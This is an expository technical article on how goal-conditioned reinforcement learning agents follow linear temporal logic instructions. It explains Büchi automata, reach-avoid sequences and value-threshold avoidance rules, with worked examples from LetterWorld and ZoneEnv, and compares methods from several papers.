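# Reach-avoid sequences as the interface for goal-conditioned agents that follow temporal-logic instructions

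## Temporal-logic instructions, automata and goal-conditioned agents

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must and must not happen over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, have since used it to give agents instructions. For example, "Do not enter green until you have visited blue, then go to yellow" can be written as a short formula with exactly one meaning, and a program can check at every step whether the agent is still complying with it.

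The agents relevant here combine a planner, which works out from the formula what the agent should do next, with a policy, a trained neural network that picks the actions to do it. The policy has to handle formulas it never met in training, which the literature calls zero-shot execution. Training on every formula in advance is infeasible because there can be too many. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses sets of up to 10³⁹ tasks.

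### Reinforcement learning with goals

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot might consist of its position, speed and sensor readings. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent also receives a numerical reward. It does not know the probabilities, so it has to learn from experience. A policy π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions.

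Learning aims at a policy with a high expected discounted return, that is, a high average value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The value function V(s) is the same average for an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy from there. In practice a second network learns to estimate it.

Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so a value depends on both how likely success is and how soon it comes. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses γ = 0.998 for a simulated robot, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 300 steps is worth about 0.55 at the start. A value of 0.55 may therefore mean certain success in 300 steps or a 55 per cent chance of success almost at once.

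In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal g as input alongside the state s. Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn goal, and the agent is rewarded for achieving it. A single network thus learns to reach blue when the goal is "blue" and yellow when the goal is "yellow". The designer chooses what to use as g, and most of the differences between methods in this field come from that choice.

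### What the formulas mean

An LTL formula is about atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false in a state, such as "the agent is in a blue zone". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it, called an assignment. For example, the assignment is {blue} inside a blue zone, the empty set on open ground, and {red, magenta} where a red and a magenta region overlap. A run of the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … yields a sequence of assignments L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …. Whether the formula is true depends only on this sequence, so if a fast robot crosses the corner of a zone between two time steps, the crossing doesn't count as a visit to the zone.

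The methods all assume that L is known, so the agent does not have to learn what counts as green, but it must still be able to perceive green. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent with only "blue" sensors, which cannot learn to find green regions that appear in random places.

Formulas combine propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) and operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. Five formulas about coloured zones cover most of what is needed.

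| Formula | Meaning | What a finite run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| F blue | Reach blue at some time | The first blue state satisfies it; nothing can break it |
| ¬green U yellow | Reach yellow, and stay out of green until then | Yellow satisfies it; green before yellow breaks it |
| G ¬magenta | Never be in magenta | The first magenta state breaks it; no finite run satisfies it |
| GF blue | Visit blue again and again, forever | Nothing |
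| FG green | From some moment on, stay in green forever | Nothing |

Most of the prohibitions in the experiments use the until operator, U. Let w be the sequence of assignments and w[i…] its suffix from step i onwards. Then w satisfies φ U ψ exactly when there is a j ≥ 0 such that w[j…] satisfies ψ, and w[i…] satisfies φ for every i with 0 ≤ i < j.

In ¬green U yellow, the prohibition on green begins at the step where the until has to hold. When the formula stands alone, that is step 0, so an agent that starts in a green zone has already failed. The prohibition covers only the steps before the first yellow state, and the agent may enter green afterwards. A state that is both green and yellow therefore still satisfies the formula. This makes no difference if zones never overlap. If they do, the formula ¬green U (yellow ∧ ¬green) is needed to require that the yellow state itself be free of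 green.

The agent breaks the prohibition when it enters a state that is green and not yellow before it has visited any yellow state. Guo and colleagues point out that the whole trajectory then fails, whatever the agent does afterwards. The until operator also requires the agent to reach yellow eventually, so an agent that wanders forever on open ground also fails to satisfy the formula. However, no single step shows this failure, and a finite episode of such wandering leaves the formula undecided.

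In a larger formula, the position of the until operator determines when a prohibition starts and ends. The instruction about green, blue and yellow at the head of this section is ¬green U (blue ∧ F yellow), which bans green only until the agent reaches blue, so it may cross green on its way to yellow. The formula ¬green U (blue ∧ (¬green U yellow)) extends the ban until the agent reaches yellow. An agent can sometimes recover from breaking a prohibition. One of Jackermeier and Abate's test formulas is F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)) ∧ F magenta. An agent that visits green and then enters blue before reaching yellow has failed that attempt, but F requires only *some* visit to green from which the until holds, so the agent can return to green and try again.

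### Büchi automata and jump transitions

An agent needs memory to follow such an instruction. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with F red ∧ FG yellow, which requires the agent to visit red at some time and, from some moment on, stay in yellow forever. From the same position, the agent should head for red if it has not been there yet and for yellow if it has, but the state of the environment does not record whether it has visited red.

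A Büchi automaton is a finite machine with a start state, some states marked as accepting, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the assignment just read. It accepts an infinite sequence of assignments if it can read the sequence while passing through accepting states infinitely often. For every LTL formula, there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula. Three states are enough for ¬green U yellow. The automaton starts in a waiting state. An assignment containing yellow moves it to an accepting state, where it stays. An assignment containing green but not yellow moves it to a trap, a non-accepting state it can never leave. Any other assignment leaves it waiting. The edge into the trap represents the prohibition on green before yellow.

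FG yellow is harder, because at no point can a machine reading the sequence know that the agent has left yellow for the last time. The usual remedy is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Its states fall into an initial part and an accepting part, and all accepting states lie in the latter. Within each part, the assignment fixes the next state. The only way across is a jump transition, also written ε-transition, which changes the automaton state without reading an assignment. A run can jump at most once, since nothing leads back. (An automaton that needs no guess, such as the one for ¬green U yellow, can lie wholly in the accepting part.)

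Here is how the automaton of Abate and colleagues for F red ∧ FG yellow works:

1. It starts in q₀. While the agent crosses open ground it reads empty assignments and remains there. If the agent passes through yellow it also remains, because red is still outstanding.
2. The agent enters a red zone. The automaton reads {red} and moves to q₁, where only FG yellow is left to achieve.
3. The agent drives to a yellow zone. The automaton is still in q₁, which is not accepting, and would stay in q₁ forever if nothing else happened.
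4. The agent takes the jump to q₂, the accepting state. The robot does not move; only the automaton state changes. The jump amounts to a declaration that yellow will hold at every step from now on.
5. As long as each new assignment contains yellow, the automaton loops in q₂, visiting an accepting state every time. If this goes on forever, it accepts.
6. Should the robot drift out of the zone even for one step, the declaration was false, and the run can no longer be accepting.

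*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, describes the jump as the agent's "guess". A wrong guess makes the automaton's run fail, but the agent's path may still satisfy the formula. The same path would have counted as a success if the agent had jumped later, after returning to yellow for good. During learning, the jump is one more action that the policy can choose.

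Abate and colleagues prefer this kind of automaton for two reasons. A visit to an accepting state converts easily into a reward, and, for the automata that the standard constructions produce, letting the agent make the guess does not lower the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Because the automaton serves as memory, the policy can choose its action from the current environment state and the current automaton state alone. The program does not have to build the combined system explicitly; it reads L(s) after each step and updates the automaton.

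For a single fixed formula, this is nearly enough, because one can train a separate policy for each automaton state. But a new formula produces a new automaton, and a policy trained earlier cannot use its states. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) describe the challenge as finding a representation of automaton states that a policy can learn from and that carries over to unseen tasks.

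### LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and FlatWorld

Nearly all the evidence comes from three small simulated worlds, which differ in ways that bear on avoidance.

LetterWorld, from Vaezipoor and colleagues, is a 7 by 7 grid. Twelve letters, the atomic propositions, each appear on two randomly chosen squares, so letters occupy 24 of the 49 squares. The agent receives the whole grid as input, centred on itself, and moves up, down, left or right. If it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. No square holds two letters, so only 13 assignments can occur: the twelve single letters and the empty set. The agent must move at every step, so Abate and colleagues leave out tasks that require staying on a letter. To avoid letters, the agent has to find a path around their squares, and an instruction that forbids five letters blocks ten squares.

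ZoneEnv, also from Vaezipoor and colleagues, is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two each in blue, green, magenta and yellow. The agent is a simulated robot that controls its acceleration and steering and senses the zones by lidar, which measures distances in many directions. The zones and the robot start each episode in new random positions. Avoiding a zone takes motor control as well as choosing a route, because the robot has momentum and must start turning before it reaches the edge. In the version that Jackermeier and Abate use, touching a wall ends the episode with a penalty.

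Later papers have changed ZoneEnv in different ways, so results under that name are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues vary the size of the zones and the number per colour, add up to six more colours, and build a variant with overlapping regions. Abate and colleagues use eight colours and a different lidar. In Jackermeier and colleagues' variant, all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode once the agent enters a purple zone.

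FlatWorld is a flat square in which the agent moves in one of eight compass directions. Jackermeier and Abate adopted it from earlier work by Voloshin and others because its coloured regions overlap. Several propositions can therefore be true at once, and a task may require the agent to reach a place that is both red and magenta. Guo and colleagues exclude FlatWorld from their experiments because its layout never changes and the policy receives only the agent's x and y coordinates. Their objection seems fair for avoidance, because a policy can memorise where green lies on a fixed map, and success there is weak evidence that it could avoid green on a new one.

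### What a bare goal leaves out

The simplest choice for the slot g is a single proposition, which the planner hands to the policy. GCRL-LTL (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) trains policies that take goals of this form. For example, a robot in ZoneEnv might be given the instruction ¬green U yellow when a green zone lies between it and the nearest yellow one. The planner finds that reaching yellow advances the automaton, so it passes "yellow" to the policy.

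The policy then acts according to π(a | s, yellow). The planner would also pass on "yellow" for the instruction F yellow, which forbids nothing. Since the policy's inputs are the same in both cases, so is its distribution over actions, and it is as likely to drive through green under one instruction as under the other. The lidar shows where the green zone is, but neither input indicates that green is forbidden. The policy cannot have learned to avoid green in general, because green is the goal in other episodes.

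More training of the same kind does not help, because discounting favors the shorter, forbidden route through green. If that route takes 150 steps and the detour 200, then with γ = 0.998 their discounted values are about 0.74 and 0.67. The better the policy has learned to reach yellow, the more reliably it will take the forbidden route. The automaton registers the violation only once the robot is in the green zone. The edge that leads to the trap encodes the prohibition, but the planner drops it when it reduces the step to a goal. The prohibition has to be passed on separately from the goal, either as a further input to the policy or as a check on what the policy does.

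## Turning a formula into reach sets and avoid sets

Jackermeier and Abate replace the goal with a pair of sets so that the policy also receives the prohibition. The reach set lists the assignments that complete the current step, and the avoid set lists the assignments the agent must not produce before then. For F yellow, the reach set contains {yellow} and the avoid set is empty. For ¬green U yellow, the reach set is the same but the avoid set contains {green}, so the two instructions now give the policy different inputs. A program can compute both sets from the automaton alone, without any training or knowledge of where the zones are.

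### The procedure

The first step is to build the automaton. Jackermeier and Abate's code does this with Rabinizer 4, a program that translates LTL formulas into limit-deterministic Büchi automata. The input is a plain-text formula, for example `(!blue U green) & F yellow`.

The second step is to find the ways of satisfying the formula from the current automaton state. Since the automaton has finitely many states, an accepting run must keep returning to some accepting state, so it has to reach an accepting cycle, meaning a loop that contains at least one accepting state. For a task that the agent can finish, such as F blue, the cycle is just one accepting state that leads back to itself. A depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it goes before backing up to try the next, lists the paths to all such cycles:

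```
search(q, path, last):
    # path: the states visited before q, numbered from 0
    # last: the number of the latest accepting state, or -1 if none
    found = {}
    if q is accepting:
        last = length(path)
    path' = path followed by q
    for each input a (an assignment or a jump):
        q' = delta(q, a)
        if q' is already on path':
            if number of q' <= last:
                add (path', loop back to q') to found
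        else:
            add the results of search(q', path', last) to found
    return found

start with search(current state, empty path, -1)
```

When the search reaches a state already on the path, it has found a loop from that state to the end of the path. The loop contains an accepting state exactly when the latest accepting state on the path is at or after the start of the loop, which the comparison with `last` checks. The pseudocode differs from the published algorithm in two details. It appends q to the path before looking for repeats, so that waiting in a state never counts as a separate step, and it records where each loop closes.

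The third step turns each path into sets. Let δ(q, a) be the state that the automaton enters from q on reading the assignment a, and let q₁, q₂, … be the states on the path, with the loop repeated forever. Jackermeier and Abate define, for each step i,

Aᵢ⁺ = { a : δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁ }

Aᵢ⁻ = { a : a ∉ Aᵢ⁺ and δ(qᵢ, a) ≠ qᵢ }

Here Aᵢ⁺ is the reach set and Aᵢ⁻ the avoid set. The reach-avoid sequence for the path is

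σ = ((A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …)

When the automaton is in state qᵢ, each assignment moves it to the next state on the path, moves it to some other state, or leaves it in qᵢ. The policy receives the first group of assignments as its reach set and the second as its avoid set. Assignments in neither set are neutral.

The sets contain assignments rather than individual propositions. An avoid set whose only member is {b, d} excludes states where b and d are the only true propositions, but it still allows states where only b is true. To keep an agent out of red wherever red may overlap with other colours, the avoid set must therefore list every assignment that includes red.

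The search usually returns several paths. The planner uses the value function to help choose one and gives that path's sequence to the policy until the automaton changes state, then searches again from the new state. The change may be progress even if the agent didn't cause it, since external events can also change the automaton's state, as Jackermeier and colleagues note in an early workshop version of their paper.

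### A worked example

One of Jackermeier and Abate's test formulas for ZoneEnv, which Guo and colleagues also use, is

¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow))

Under this formula, the agent must go to blue or magenta, then to yellow, and stay out of green until it gets there. Zones in ZoneEnv never overlap, so only five assignments can occur, one for each colour and the empty one for open ground. The automaton needs four states. Each row below gives the next state for each assignment.

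| State | What is left to do | Open ground | Blue | Magenta | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | The whole formula | q₀ | q₁ | q₁ | q₀ | trap |
| q₁ | ¬green U yellow | q₁ | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | trap |
| q₂ (accepting) | Nothing | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |
| trap | Impossible to satisfy | trap | trap | trap | trap | trap |

A visit to yellow before blue or magenta does not count, so it leaves q₀ unchanged. It also does no harm, because the agent can come back to yellow later.

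The search starts in q₀ with an empty path. Open ground and yellow lead back to q₀, but that loop contains no accepting state, so the search discards it. Blue and magenta both lead to q₁, and from there yellow leads to q₂. Since q₂ is accepting and loops to itself, the search records the path q₀, q₁, q₂. It also follows green into the trap, where it finds only a loop without an accepting state. There is thus one path, and the definitions turn it into this sequence:

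| Step | Reach set | Avoid set | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ to q₁ | {blue}, {magenta} | {green} | Open ground, {yellow} |
| q₁ to q₂ | {yellow} | {green} | Open ground, {blue}, {magenta} |
| q₂ to q₂, forever | All five assignments | None | None |

In the sequence, green is in the avoid set for two steps and drops out once the agent has reached yellow. With the similar formula ¬green U (blue ∨ magenta) ∧ F yellow, green would already be permitted in the second step if the agent had not yet reached yellow, because that formula bans green only until the agent reaches blue or magenta.

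The methods differ in how they handle a reach set with two members. Jackermeier and Abate pass both {blue} and {magenta} to the policy in one set and let it choose. GenZ-LTL, the method of Guo and colleagues, allows only one reach assignment at a time, so the first step yields two candidate subgoals, and the planner chooses whether to reach blue while avoiding green or reach magenta while avoiding green. StructLTL, the method of Jackermeier and colleagues, also makes a separate sequence for each alternative, so the policy does not have to choose.

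The example is this small only because the zones don't overlap. Formally, an assignment can be any subset of the propositions, and four colours have 16 subsets. An assignment such as {blue, yellow} would satisfy the whole formula and take the automaton straight from q₀ to q₂. The search would then list a second path, q₀, q₂. On the original path, the first avoid set would grow to eleven assignments, of which five lead to the trap and six complete the task immediately. Jackermeier and colleagues exclude such cases by defining both sets over only the assignments that occur in some state of the environment, so the designer has to know which assignments those are.

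A program that computes avoid sets also needs the trap to be explicit. Some descriptions of automata omit edges after which acceptance is impossible. If the edge for green is missing from q₀, no assignment leads to the trap, and the definitions give an avoid set without green. The program must restore the missing edges first, or the prohibition is lost, as it is with a bare goal.

### Prohibitions that never end

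An instruction such as G ¬magenta puts magenta into the avoid set of every step. Take F (blue ∧ F yellow) ∧ G ¬magenta, which asks the agent to visit blue, then yellow, and never to enter magenta. The automaton again has a start state, a state for "blue done", an accepting state and a trap, but now magenta leads to the trap from each of the other three. The sequence is:

| Step | Reach set | Avoid set |
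|---|---|---|
| Find blue | {blue} | {magenta} |
| Find yellow | {yellow} | {magenta} |
| Afterwards, forever | Open ground, {blue}, {green}, {yellow} | {magenta} |

In the last row, the accepting state now restricts what the agent may do. Every harmless assignment counts as "reached", so the agent completes the step again at every moment it stays out of magenta.

This holds for any formula of the form φ ∧ G ¬magenta. If a run reaches a state qᵢ on one of the listed paths and the next assignment contains magenta, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the automaton moves to a state from which it accepts nothing. That state can't be qᵢ or qᵢ₊₁, because an accepting cycle is reachable from both, so the assignment belongs to Aᵢ⁻ for every i.

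Jackermeier and Abate's test tasks include an endless task in ZoneEnv, GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ GF yellow ∧ G ¬magenta. The agent must keep visiting blue, green and yellow, and magenta is in the avoid set at every step of the loop. Since a network cannot take an infinite list as input, Jackermeier and Abate give the policy a finite sequence that repeats the loop a fixed number of times.

### Two meanings of "avoid"

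Under Jackermeier and Abate's definition, the agent should avoid any assignment that takes the automaton off the chosen path, even if the formula allows it. For example, the formula F blue ∧ F green requires visiting both colours, in either order, and forbids nothing. Its automaton has two paths from the start, one through "blue done" and one through "green done". On the blue-first path, {blue} advances the automaton to "blue done", while {green} takes it off the path to "green done". The first pair is therefore "reach blue, avoid green", and the second is "reach green, avoid nothing".

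A policy that obeys this pair will drive around a green zone on its way to blue and then come back to green. Entering green the first time would be better because it would complete half of the task.

Guo and colleagues define the avoid set differently. Their set contains every assignment that takes the automaton from q to a state q′ when no accepting run moves from q to q′. Both blue and green lie on accepting runs here, so the avoid set is empty and the planner can choose either reaching blue or reaching green as its subgoal.

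The two definitions agree on any assignment that leads to a trap, and therefore on every prohibition that can't be recovered from once broken. They can differ only on assignments after which the agent could still satisfy the formula. If Jackermeier and Abate's definition puts such an assignment in the avoid set and the agent produces it, the agent has left the plan but has not broken the formula. The policy can't tell these two outcomes apart from the reach-avoid pair, because {green} looks the same in an avoid set whether it is forbidden or just not planned.

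Jackermeier and Abate found in practice that avoiding all other automaton states can be too restrictive, and they use the value function to filter the avoid sets. In StructLTL, Jackermeier and colleagues start from the same definition but relax it with a fixed rule that keeps only assignments leading to a state from which the formula cannot be satisfied, or to an earlier state on the current path, which would undo progress. On the blue-first path, green leads to neither, so the rule drops it and the avoid set becomes empty.

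An assignment that undoes progress without making the task impossible is harder to classify. In F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)), for example, an agent that enters blue after green but before yellow can go back to green and try again. Entering blue returns a deterministic automaton to its start state. Jackermeier and Abate's definition puts the assignment {blue} in the avoid set because it leads off the planned path. Guo and colleagues' formal definition does not, because an accepting run may return to the start state and succeed on the second attempt. Taken literally, their definition of a reach subgoal would even allow {blue}, since it moves the automaton along an accepting run.

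Guo and colleagues' extraction procedure gives a different answer. Their search lists paths from the current state, and an assignment goes into the avoid set if it leads to a state other than the current one that is on none of these paths. A depth-first search does not list the detour back through the start, because that path would pass through the current state twice, so blue ends up in the avoid set. Avoiding blue is sensible for the agent, but this result weakens their reason for treating avoid sets as hard constraints. Their reason is that a violation makes the formula impossible to satisfy, but here the formula can still be satisfied after blue.

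StructLTL's rule against undoing progress has a gap in the same place. StructLTL restarts its search whenever the automaton changes state, so after the agent visits green, the current path begins at "green done" and has no earlier states. Read literally, the rule can add blue to a later pair while the agent is still looking for green, but not to the current pair once the agent has found green.

The table compares the resulting avoid sets for the current step.

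| Formula and planned step | Assignment | Jackermeier and Abate, before filtering | Guo and colleagues, formal definition | Guo and colleagues, path search | Jackermeier and colleagues, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬green U yellow; go to yellow | {green} | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| F blue ∧ F green; go to blue first | {green} | Avoid | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)); green done, go to yellow | {blue} | Avoid | Allow | Avoid | Allow |

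Only the first row contains a prohibition whose violation is permanent, and all the versions agree on that row. Anyone evaluating an agent therefore has to check whether the automaton entered a trap, because contact with an avoid set is not by itself evidence of a violation.

### Jump transitions in a sequence

A jump transition reads no assignment, so Jackermeier and Abate put the symbol ε in its reach set instead. Their example formula is (FG a) ∨ F b. With colours in place of the letters, it becomes (FG green) ∨ F blue, which means the agent must either settle in green forever or visit blue at least once.

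According to the diagram in Jackermeier and Abate, the automaton waits in q₀ until it reads blue, which takes it to an accepting state q₁ where anything may follow. It can also jump from q₀ to a second accepting state, q₂. There it loops as long as it reads green, and any other assignment sends it to the trap. In ZoneEnv this gives two sequences:

- **Visit blue.** The first pair is "reach {blue}, avoid nothing". After that, every assignment is acceptable forever.
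- **Settle in green.** The first pair is "take the jump ε, avoid {blue}". Every later pair is "reach {green}, avoid open ground, {blue}, {magenta} and {yellow}".

Blue is in the avoid set of the jump step only because it leads off the path, even though entering it would satisfy the whole formula. After the jump, the avoid set also includes open ground, so the agent has to stay where it is. Open ground was never in an avoid set in the earlier examples.

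When the policy takes the jump, the automaton moves to q₂ and the robot stays where it is. At the next ordinary action, the automaton reads the label of the state the robot was in at the jump. If the robot was on open ground, that label is in A₂⁻ and the automaton goes straight to the trap. Jackermeier and Abate therefore allow the jump only if L(s) ∉ A₂⁻, where s is the current state. In the example, the robot must already be in a green zone.

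This check rules out only jumps that fail immediately. The robot may still jump at the edge of the zone and then drift out. The check also doesn't specify where the robot should go. The first pair contains ε and blue but not green, so the policy can learn to head for green only because it also receives the second pair as input.

An agent that receives one pair at a time would have no ordinary reach assignment to aim for here. Guo and colleagues define their subgoals on ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automata, in which the same assignment may lead to several states and there are no jumps. In such an automaton for FG green, the edge into the "stay" state can be labelled {green}, which gives the agent an assignment to reach.

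### What the translation preserves and what it assumes

If the agent meets the reach sets of a sequence in order and never produces an assignment from the current avoid set, every assignment either leaves the automaton in its current state or moves it to the next state on the path. The automaton therefore follows the path into the accepting cycle and repeats that cycle forever. By a theorem of Sickert and others that Jackermeier and colleagues cite, the automaton accepts exactly the sequences of assignments that satisfy the formula, so the agent satisfies the formula. This argument does not depend on how the policy works. It also holds for a sequence with a jump, provided the agent takes the jump at the right time.

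An agent can satisfy the formula without following a particular sequence. For example, an agent following the blue-first sequence for F blue ∧ F green can enter green first by mistake and still satisfy the formula. But the full list contains at least one path for every satisfiable formula. If any continuation satisfies the formula, an accepting run exists, and removing its detours leaves a path to an accepting cycle that the search will find. Whether the robot can carry out that path depends on the layout and the policy.

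The guarantee also covers only complete sequences. An agent that has met every pair in a shortened sequence for G ¬magenta has obeyed the prohibition so far, but may still break it at the next step. The sets contain no deadline, so an agent can respect every avoid set forever without satisfying the current reach set.

Reach sets and avoid sets are made of assignments, but the agent moves through states. The labelling function L maps each state to an assignment, and the argument depends on L being correct. If L returns the empty assignment when the robot is in a green zone, the automaton in the worked example stays in q₀ and the program records no violation. Jackermeier and colleagues list their reliance on a ground-truth labelling function as a limitation. In ZoneEnv the simulator supplies the labels, but a robot with a camera would have to infer them, and any error would affect both its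 behaviour and the check on that behaviour.

A prohibition also needs a proposition for what it forbids. ZoneEnv has no proposition for touching a wall, so a state at the wall has the same assignment as any other state on open ground, and no avoid set can separate them. The agents learn to keep away from walls only because they receive a penalty for touching them. To forbid touching a wall in one instruction and allow it in the next, the designer would first have to add a proposition for it.

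## Avoidance by value-function threshold in agents trained only to reach goals

One way to enforce an avoid set is to leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions while it runs. In *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Qiu, Mao and Zhu take this approach with GCRL-LTL, whose policy receives only a goal. At each step, a short rule checks whether the agent could soon enter a forbidden zone and, if so, overrides the policy's preferred action.

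Training uses no temporal-logic formulas. In ZoneEnv, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a zone of the colour drawn for the episode and no penalty for crossing other colours on the way. Besides the policy, training produces two estimates, and the avoidance rule uses only these. V(s, g) estimates the value of state s when the agent heads for goal g. Q(s, g, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then heads for g.

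### Planning with goal-to-goal values

The planner compares routes through the automaton before the agent sets out. V(s, blue) estimates how well the agent can reach blue from its current position, but the planner also needs an estimate of how well the agent could then get from blue to yellow. Qiu and colleagues therefore train a goal-to-goal value function 𝒱(s, g, g′), which estimates how well the policy gets from g to g′ in the layout observed from s.

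They train it on recorded trajectories. Suppose the agent was in state sⱼ, then passed through a blue zone in state sₜ, and later reached yellow. The program adjusts 𝒱 to reduce the squared error

(V(sₜ, yellow) − 𝒱(sⱼ, blue, yellow))²

After many such examples, 𝒱 approximates an average over the places and speeds at which the agent passes through blue.

The planner then turns the automaton into a graph in which each node stands for a goal, and gives each edge the weight

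W = −log 𝒱(s, g, g′)

If several propositions must hold at once, GCRL-LTL uses the largest weight among the possible pairs. Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the values, so the path with the smallest total weight has the largest product of values. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, each value approaches the probability of reaching the next goal, and the product approaches a rough estimate of the probability of completing the path. With the γ of 0.998 used in ZoneEnv, the planner favours quick routes as well as reliable ones.

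This example uses the earlier formula ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)), which lets the agent go to yellow through blue or magenta. The values below are invented, and the first leg starts from the agent's initial position.

| Route | Value of first leg | Value of second leg | Product | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, then yellow | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Magenta, then yellow | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

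Magenta is easier to reach, but the planner chooses blue because the whole route has the lower weight.

Suppose a green zone lies between blue and yellow, and the value of the second leg would be only 0.50 for an agent that drove around it. The blue route would then be worth 0.40, and the magenta route, if it has no green nearby, would be the better choice at 0.54. The planner still chooses blue because its weights don't account for the ban on green. In the automaton, the ban is part of the condition for waiting in a state, while an edge's weight depends only on the goals at its two ends. 𝒱 doesn't reflect the ban either, since the agent crossed green freely during training and 0.75 is the value of driving straight through. The planner would compute the same weights for F ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ F yellow), which forbids nothing. Jackermeier and Abate use a layout like this to argue that planning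 should include avoid sets.

Physical obstacles do affect the weights. Qiu and colleagues also test a simulated four-legged robot in a building of 16 rooms, where obstacles block some of the room centres. The robot can't walk through obstacles, so path segments that lead past them have low values. On five tasks of increasing length, the planner had success rates of 87 to 97 per cent, compared with 53 to 72 per cent when the program chose an accepting path at random. The planner can therefore route the robot around obstacles, but not around zones that it can physically cross but is forbidden to enter.

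For an endless instruction, the planner finds the lightest path p to each candidate accepting state and the lightest cycle q back to it. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and compares the costs

w(p) + 5 w(q)

For example, a path of weight 0.2 with a cycle of weight 0.5 has a total weight of 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.7. The planner prefers a path of weight 0.9 with a cycle of weight 0.3, because its total is lower, at 0.9 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.4. The factor of 5 replaces infinitely many repetitions. An exact product would be zero for every cycle whose value is below 1, so the planner could not rank those cycles. The implementation computes all the weights once, from the initial state of the episode. Qiu and colleagues suggest replanning every few steps to improve this.

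### The avoidance rule

The agent then pursues the goals on the chosen path in order. For each step, the condition for waiting in the current automaton state specifies which zones are forbidden. If the automaton may wait only while ¬green ∧ ¬magenta holds, the agent has to stay out of both colours. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It computes V(s, g) for each forbidden goal g and picks the g with the highest value.
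2. If that value is below a threshold σ, it ignores the prohibitions and takes the action with the highest Q-value for the current goal.
3. Otherwise, it blocks the action with the highest Q-value for the forbidden zone, since this is the action that heads for it. It then finds the best remaining action for the goal.
4. On a grid, it takes this remaining action. In a continuous world, it adds the action with the lowest Q-value for the forbidden zone, which moves the robot away from it, and carries out the sum of the two.

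Suppose that the instruction is ¬(green ∨ magenta) U yellow and σ = 0.85. A green zone lies directly above the robot on the map, and yellow lies behind it, slightly to the right. The value function gives V(s, green) = 0.90 and V(s, magenta) = 0.55, so the rule considers only green. The Q-values, again invented, are:

| Action | Q for yellow | Q for green |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.87 |
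| Left | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Down | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The robot would go up if there were no prohibition, or if V(s, green) were 0.84. Because V(s, green) is 0.90, which exceeds the threshold, the rule blocks "up", the action with the highest Q-value for green. The best remaining action for yellow is "right", and the action that leads away from green is "down". The robot combines them by moving diagonally down and to the right. On a grid, it would just move right.

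The rule compares all available actions, which is impossible when the actions are continuous motor commands. Qiu and colleagues therefore train four movement skills in advance, one for each direction in the table. The reward for each skill is the robot's speed in its direction minus a small penalty for sideways speed. In ZoneEnv, each skill takes 500,000 training steps, 2 million in total, and the goal-reaching policy then chooses among the four skills. The designer has to know which movements will be useful. Four compass directions are an obvious choice for a robot on a flat plane, but a robot arm has no equally obvious set.

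### What the threshold measures

V(s, green) estimates how well the agent could enter green if that were its goal. Avoidance requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to enter green while heading for yellow. The two quantities often rise together, since an agent has to be close to a zone before it can enter it by accident, but either can be high while the other is low.

For a policy that always reaches its goal, the threshold is equivalent to a distance in time. In ZoneEnv, 0.998⁸¹ is about 0.85, so the rule becomes active when the robot could reach the forbidden zone within about 81 steps, whether it is driving towards the zone or away from it. False alarms are therefore common where zones lie close together. If yellow is next to green, the rule stays active for the whole final approach to yellow and keeps pushing the robot away from green, which may also push it away from yellow.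 The robot can then run out of time without breaking any prohibition.

The rule can also miss real dangers, because V is low for a zone that the policy has not learned to reach reliably. Suppose the policy takes 20 steps to reach green but succeeds in only 85 per cent of its attempts. The value is then about 0.82, which is below a threshold of σ = 0.85, so the rule does not trigger even if the green zone lies directly in the robot's path. Avoidance thus depends on how reliably the agent can reach the zones it must avoid. Guo and colleagues instead train a value function for the worst violation that will occur if the agent continues with its current policy, which is much closer to what avoidance requires.

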